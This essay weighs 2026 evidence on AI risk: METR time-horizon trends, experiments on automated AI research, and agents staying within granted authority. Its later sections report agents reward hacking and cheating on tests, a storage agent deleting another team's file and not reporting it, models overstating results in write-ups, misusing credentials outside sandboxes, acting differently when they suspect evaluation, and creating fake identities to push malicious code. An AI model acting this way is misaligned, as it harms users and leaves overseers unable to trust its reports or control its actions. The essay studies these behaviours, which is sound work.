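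- The US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing over 100 children.
- Israeli officers said that AI target selection made them feel morally absolved when they killed civilians, because the machine had made the choice.
- The insurer UnitedHealth allegedly used a model with a massive error rate to deny claims.
- Chatbots have encouraged people to kill themselves.

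These cases involve different problems. If the allegation is true, the insurer used AI against its own customers, which is close to misuse. The military cases are mostly about delegation, since people let a system make a decision and then didn't check it properly or stopped feeling responsible for it. A chatbot that encourages suicide is presumably doing something its developer never intended, so it may well be misaligned. Grossman makes a good case for paying attention to present harms, but several of them support the worry about how AI systems behave when people trust them.

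Some of the worst possibilities have little to do with misalignment. If a government used AI to watch every citizen and pick out dissidents, better alignment would probably make things worse for them, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument implies. People who expect this kind of future have good reason to put laws and limits on power ahead of alignment research.

It is less clear that warnings about extinction crowd out everything else. Researchers and parliaments have limited time, so some competition is likely. But public alarm about one danger can also help with another. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reported that fear of losing control of AI models was growing in late September, while researchers and lawmakers called for stronger safeguards. Some safeguards would help with both kinds of danger.

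Misuse and misalignment also often depend on the same capability. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing them there. A criminal could have directed the same models at a target of their choice. Keeping criminals away from the models wouldn't have stopped the July break-in, and even if most agents behaved better, a criminal could still use one that complies with harmful requests. Stronger security at Hugging Face would have helped against both kinds of attack. As AI gets better at hacking, both risks are likely to grow, so evidence that one is growing is a poor reason to dismiss the other.

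### Whether the warners' interests discredit the warning

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public. Ball finds it odd that the panic began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, resigned, and is dismayed that so few journalists asked why Coxon's opinion should carry such weight. In Ball's view, technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and the idea that those inventions might kill everyone fits that myth.

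Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how governments or armies would respond to an attack. But LeCun and Jordan aren't experts on that either, so the same doubt applies to their confidence that nothing terrible will happen. The claim that the industry imposed the story also fits the history badly, because Ball mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Turing and Wiener were worried decades before there was an AI industry.

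The sceptics disagree about what the companies gain from warnings about AI. Marcus thinks that whenever someone shouts that AI will kill everyone, investors "toss in billions more", and that the warnings have concentrated power in OpenAI and Anthropic. Jordan suspects that the companies want to be able to tell public shareholders, once they have them, that they missed their targets because they were busy saving humanity. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In November Marcus reported that Anthropic's perceived value had fallen by 25% within weeks, though he attributed the fall to troubles elsewhere in the market. LeCun has an interest too, because his new company, AMI Labs, is betting on a different kind of AI and could benefit if investors lose faith in language models.

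People who work on protecting against AI risk benefit when their warnings are believed. The danger may still be real, but it makes sense to ask people who don't have that interest.

Many people who worry about AI have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and told the BBC in September that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". Coxon gave up his job, although Jordan says that young people who resign like this already have their stock options. MIRI is a non-profit. Just after winning a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone.

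Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, gives an account that is more useful to undecided readers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In early 2025 his main objection was that AI would need to want things before it could want to kill people. He now thinks most of his objections from that time were ones that occur to everybody first and have well-known replies, and he asks sceptics to answer those replies. He still doesn't take a position on how large the risk is.

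The worried experts aren't fully independent of one another. Many have read the same few books, and safety organisations also need worried donors. Marcus puts total funding for people who warn of doom at perhaps a billion dollars. The number of worried experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right, but it is enough to show that the warning doesn't come only from people who profit from AI.

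Karpf thinks Amodei means what he writes but isn't worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf's main concern is who would enforce the promises. Amodei has proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the same access as an employee so that they can check its safety work. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines.

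Pay is another problem. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, while those who earn the same will probably depend on funders with a large stake in Anthropic. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed. Embedded evaluators could still spot problems that outsiders would miss, so the proposal seems worth adopting, but not as a substitute for supervisors whom the company can't remove.

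Karpf's argument also gets stronger if Amodei is right about the danger, because letting Anthropic shape its own rules then leaves a company under intense commercial pressure to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. If Amodei is wrong, the main effect is to give Anthropic an unfair advantage over its competitors.

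## How fast AI capability is growing

The first disagreement is about capability. In his warning about 2027, Amodei assumes that AI systems will keep improving at their recent pace or faster, while LeCun and Marcus think most of the impressive gains come from fields where a computer can check the answer.

### Measuring AI by how long people take

Most AI tests produce a percentage score, which is hard to relate to real work. The evaluator METR instead measures a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

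METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, these people earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or hadn't finished after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. AI agents then attempt the same tasks with no time limit.

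For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. The curve works with the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to 16.

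In an invented example, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1 succeeds at four-hour tasks 80% of the time and at 48-hour tasks 25% of the time. An owner who wants a 99% chance of success has to stick to tasks that would take a person no more than about 10 minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with the unreliability that Rabanser and colleagues found.

The 16 hours are also a person's time and not the agent's, which might finish the same task in 20 minutes.

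### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 (2023) and about five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but it has doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023 and every 89 days (about 2.9 months) since 2024.

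The choice of rate matters a lot. A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes 3.3 times as long in a year, while one that doubles every 4.3 months becomes about seven times as long.

The evidence from 2026 favours the faster rate. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). By February, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April, at 16 hours or more.

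*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents new measurements that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

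### Extending the trend to a working month

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. To get from 16 hours to 167, the horizon has to double

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 times.

Starting from April 2026, that takes about 15 months at the faster rate and 24 months at the slower one. AI agents would then complete half of all month-long tasks of this kind by July 2027 or April 2028.

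The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview ranges from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the answer depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies.

| Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 18 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 15 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |

METR itself warns against this kind of extrapolation, and the limits of its data support the warning. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview fell in a range with few tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version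 of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

METR can't easily fix this by adding longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the tasks were ready, the best models might well be able to do most of them.

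The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the faster rate the horizon would reach a working month about five months earlier or later than calculated. The check couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and bias the doubling time.

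*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a more fundamental, statistical objection to the apparent speed-up since 2023. In its re-analysis of 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although it is the same tenfold increase. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the speed-up may not be real.

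At least some of the growth must be real, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed five hours about nine months later. The horizon doubled roughly every four months over that period, and all of that growth was beyond the range of easy tasks.

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue to month-long tasks. A month-long project usually involves deciding what to make, waiting for other people and changing the plan halfway, all of which are hard to include in a self-contained test with a right answer.

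### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's November update tried to cover some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

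Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the gap. Much of the recent progress comes from this method, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. It is easy to apply when a computer can run the code or check the proof, and hard when success is vague or takes months to show. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, likewise reports faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that other fields may not have sped up as much.

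Even in software, agents do worse on real jobs than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons predicted from models' benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's horizon at that success rate was about 12 minutes in September.

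OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth. This seems right for anyone who wants to know when an agent can replace an engineer. The size of the gap is less certain, because people had solved many of METR's tasks, while some of the jobs inside OpenAI may have been impossible for anyone. Naam discusses this objection.

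Low reliability is also less reassuring when AI is used for hacking, because an intruder needs to succeed only once, whereas a firm needs its bill-paying agent to get nearly every payment right. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The 50% horizon may therefore be a better guide to the danger from hacking than the 80% horizon.

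The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

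The share of freelance projects on which an AI agent's work was acceptable to a client rose from one in 40 to two in five within 13 months. This is the best evidence that AI has improved at more than the tasks a computer can mark. A client could still reject the agent's work on most projects, and each project comes with a brief, so somebody else has already decided what is worth doing, but the improvement is hard to call slow.

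### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All of these trends could accelerate if AI systems sped up AI research. The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, without payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

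The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, because the remaining 20% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.2.

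METR's team does not seem to have foreseen a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The public evidence allows a milder reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that it fits quite well with a single large jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. When METR included every developer's models, its estimate fell to 1.4.

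Anthropic had been less open about the speed-up in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public version of a document said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Other companies may be further behind. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's own thresholds for automated and accelerated AI research as not reached. Despite the faster pace at Anthropic, METR agrees with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

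Full recursive self-improvement requires AI that can do AI research without people, not just tools that make a human team twice as fast. In 2026, three groups ran experiments on parts of this capability.

### Three experiments on automated research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of "research taste" that involves designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test wrote no code. It described each experiment to a second AI system, which ran it and reported back. The second system stayed the same throughout, so the tested model's programming skill did not affect the result.

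Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, had a numerical score. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and everyone had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

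Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so the newest models reach the experts' level much sooner than their predecessors did. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without a similar acceleration.

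Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, set two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

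*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no numerical target. It gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference. They scored one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

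The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours, both agents had dropped their most ambitious goals. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

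Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, have argued publicly that AI will advance gradually. Still, both papers exceeded the conference's length limit, so even an impartial reviewer could have rejected them.

### How the findings can all be true

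The three experiments differ in how much the researchers decided in advance. In TasteVal, people had chosen the problem and a way to score it, and feedback came quickly. Epoch AI also supplied a goal, but the models had to find a new idea to reach it. The agents in the Princeton-led study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as an answer. Performance got worse as the AI had to decide more. Anthropic's automated project on supervising stronger models fits this pattern, since its agents did extremely well after people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

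The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5, which did best in TasteVal, is newer than any of the models that failed the other two groups' tasks when they didn't already know the answer. If efficiency doubles every three months, an age difference of a few months could explain part of the contrast. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, which should help separate the two explanations.

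A doubled pace at Anthropic is also compatible with agents that can't do research alone. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If, for illustration, AI did 60% of the work ten times as fast, research would speed up by about 2.2 times. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the speedup would be only 2.5 times, because people would still need just as long for the other 40%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments, but that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from speeding up as much.

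The speed-up can't get much beyond that ceiling unless AI takes over work that people still do. TasteVal suggests it has started to. If choosing experiments were half of the remaining work, and AI could do it ten times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise to 3.6. The last 20% of the work would include deciding which questions matter and noticing that a project has failed, which the agents did badly in the summer of 2026. How quickly they improve at this probably matters more for recursive self-improvement than whether the time horizon doubles every four months or every seven.

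Hacking needs much less of that kind of judgement, so AI agents could become capable of the attack Amodei describes while they are still writing papers that reviewers reject.

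## Whether AI agents stay within the authority they are given

An AI system that can break into thousands of computers is much less worrying if it reliably touches only what its users have told it to. People who expect serious risk within years think agents will keep overstepping as they become more capable. Those who see AI as a normal technology think companies can hold agents to their limits, mostly with controls that don't depend on the agents behaving well. Until 2026, people argued largely from anecdotes like the Replit deletion. Researchers have since measured how often many models overstep, and the rates vary widely.

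### How often agents cheat

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of *reward hacking*, getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the job. Agents attempt ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

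| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, these rates are imprecise. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best few models means little. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan has a conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

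The spread in cheating rates is partly good news, because it means capable AI doesn't have to cheat often. Anthropic cut its models' rate by more than two thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But the models at the bottom of the table are also on the market, and a firm that chooses an agent on price may never check its cheating rate.

Models from earlier in 2026 did worse than the best current ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model in AISI's hacking tests, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. CyberScoop reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that researchers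 attributed it to training. This counts against both the idea that smarter models inevitably behave worse and the hope that they will behave better without anyone working on it.

Explicit rules reduced cheating by AI agents but did not eliminate it in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security firm Dreadnode that used 22 models and 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, often by searching the internet for published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more under that instruction, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

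Some of the original 33% was arguably initiative, since users often want an agent to look up an answer, but the 8.5% is harder to excuse. Kouremetis also found far more cheating than earlier audits had. The US standards agency NIST, for example, had found it in only 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench. The models and methods differed, but a very low rate may partly reflect a less thorough search.

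### Using access that nobody granted

Looking up the answer to a puzzle is very different from abusing someone's access, but Anthropic runs a test that comes closer to measuring such abuse. In this test, it puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often the model uses files or credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from outside the sandbox.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

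The fall from 39% to 3.3% is the best evidence that developers can quickly reduce this kind of behaviour once they decide to. The later change to 3.1% is too small to mean much, but hacking ability kept rising. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Amodei's warning about 2027 assumes that misbehaviour stays roughly level as capability grows. That happened in the last step, but over the whole period misbehaviour fell by more than 90%. Two steps are too few to establish a trend.

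### From a test to ordinary use

A rate of 3.1% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 misuses credentials in three out of every hundred jobs. Anthropic built the scenarios so that the model had an opportunity to overstep, and most real jobs offer no such opportunity. A rough way to connect the two is

rate in ordinary use = share of jobs with an opportunity × rate when there is one.

Suppose one job in 1,000 leaves usable credentials where an agent can find them, and the agent misuses them in 3% of those jobs. It would then misuse credentials in three jobs out of 100,000. The tests measure only how often an agent misuses credentials it finds. How often it finds them depends on how carefully firms limit access, so the same model can be quite safe at one firm and dangerous at another.

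The scenarios may also miss the kinds of temptation that matter most. Gray Swan covers ordinary tasks, which makes its results more relevant to everyday work than AISI's hacking exercises, but 25 scenarios can't represent everything agents do. Neither a low cheating rate nor a low sandbox rate can rule out rare failures. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance that a tester sees no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester would therefore need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

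Monitoring models at work can reach such numbers. Anthropic found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses from the model) it monitored from Mythos 5.1. The misbehaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some separate goal, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. That is much more reassuring than 3%, but the two figures count different things, because an agent may produce 100 completions in one job. If one completion in 10,000 contained a failure, and failures were independent, about 1% of such jobs would contain one.

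Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports from public posts. An AI classifier rated about 41% of them as involving no real damage and 121, or 3.4%, as involving irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and they overrepresent failures because people rarely post about an agent that did as they asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is stricter, listing 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. These collections show that agents do overstep their authority outside laboratories, occasionally with serious harm, but not how common this is.

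### When a model suspects a test

Low rates could also mislead because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. When AISI ran alignment tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI has the same problem, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

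A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test. To see if it does, investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of in which direction, or by how much, this awareness changes behaviour.

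This matters a great deal for how to read a low rate. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of runs. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not).

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs, and its measured failure rate is 3%. These numbers are similar to those from AISI and Anthropic, although theirs come from different tests. If suspicion made no difference to the model's behavior, it would also fail 3% of the time when unsuspecting. But if it behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, all the failures would come from the other 4% of runs, and its failure rate there would be 75%. The measured rate of 3% fits both cases. Nearly all the test runs show how the model behaves when suspicious, while ordinary users may mostly be dealing with an unsuspecting one.

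A true rate near 75% seems very unlikely, because Anthropic's monitoring of models at work would presumably have found far more trouble. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in tests, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation may believe that breaking into a company's computers harms nobody. The tests would then exaggerate the danger. Testers could learn which effect is larger by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal them as tests. Until they publish such comparisons, small differences between models' rates deserve little weight.

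Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but acknowledged that the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with this rating but disputes another of Anthropic's risk judgements about the same model.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Tests can still catch problems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

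A company under heavy commercial pressure gave up a release because of how a model behaved, which Karpf and other critics of self-regulation might not have expected. The episode also shows that a newer model can behave worse than the one before it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI found a problem and fixed it. A more worrying possibility is that a company that keeps adjusting its models until one passes its tests will sometimes end up with a model that passes but still cheats elsewhere. Gray Swan's result is some evidence against this, since OpenAI couldn't have trained on Gray Swan's private test items, but a model that has learned to recognise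 tests in general could do well on private ones too.

Withholding a model from release protects customers more than it protects everyone else, because staff can keep using and testing it inside the company. The most serious incident of 2026 happened during internal testing.

### An alignment failure or a security failure?

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills, mainly to learn how the test scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

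People who read this as an alignment failure see the same tendency that Gray Swan measures, on a much larger scale. The agents pursued a good score in a way that nobody had authorised. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small-scale cheating signals trouble when more is at stake. Faisal describes some experimental support for this from research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. On this reading, a stronger sandbox would have stopped the break-in without making the agents any less likely to attempt one.

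On the security reading, people set up a dangerous test badly. Veiga mentions observers who pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI case and in similar ones at Anthropic. Testers have a good reason to do this, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if its safeguards make it refuse. But the agents were therefore working on hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards, in an environment that turned out to have a way out. Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as mainly a security story and argue that alignment alone couldn't prevent them. If so, we could then learn little from the incident about an agent that pays bills with its safeguards on.

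Anthropic's own incidents fit the security reading fairly well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what a system knows. By that standard, a model was making a mistake if it believed the company it was attacking was simulated, but would be misaligned if it noticed the company was real and carried on.

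AISI's own incident is harder to explain away. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, so they didn't need to escape from anything. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anthropic judged this behaviour severe. *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the fake identities were meant to persuade real developers to accept the code. Unauthorised action in about a fifth of runs is too frequent to be a freak event, at least for that model in that setting. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in the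 same evaluation.

The two readings are partly about different questions, since misalignment would explain why agents tried to go beyond their task, and weak security explains why they succeeded. The disagreement is over whether to rely on fixing misalignment or weak security as agents improve, and some evidence could help settle it.

Researchers could repeat the hacking tests in a sealed environment while varying what the agents believe and which safeguards are on. They would learn the most by switching the safeguards off and making it clear to the agents that outside systems are real and off limits. If attempts to attack those systems almost disappeared, confusion about the rules or the setting was probably the main cause. If agents that understood the rules kept trying, it would be hard to deny that they were misaligned. Tests with the safeguards on would show whether the version customers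 get is safe, but not whether the underlying model has improved, because the safeguards alone might be preventing the attacks.

Such tests would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. A company with excellent security would have no escapes whether its agents had tried twice or 10,000 times, but it should be less confident about next year's model if they had tried 10,000 times. The tests would also have to be realistic enough that agents didn't behave well only because they suspected they were being tested.

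In Dreadnode's July results, clear rules removed about three quarters of the cheating, which suggests that loose instructions caused much of it. The rest persisted despite explicit prohibitions, so loose instructions and misconfigured networks can't explain all of the cheating. Later figures from Anthropic and Gray Swan suggest that this remainder may have shrunk since.

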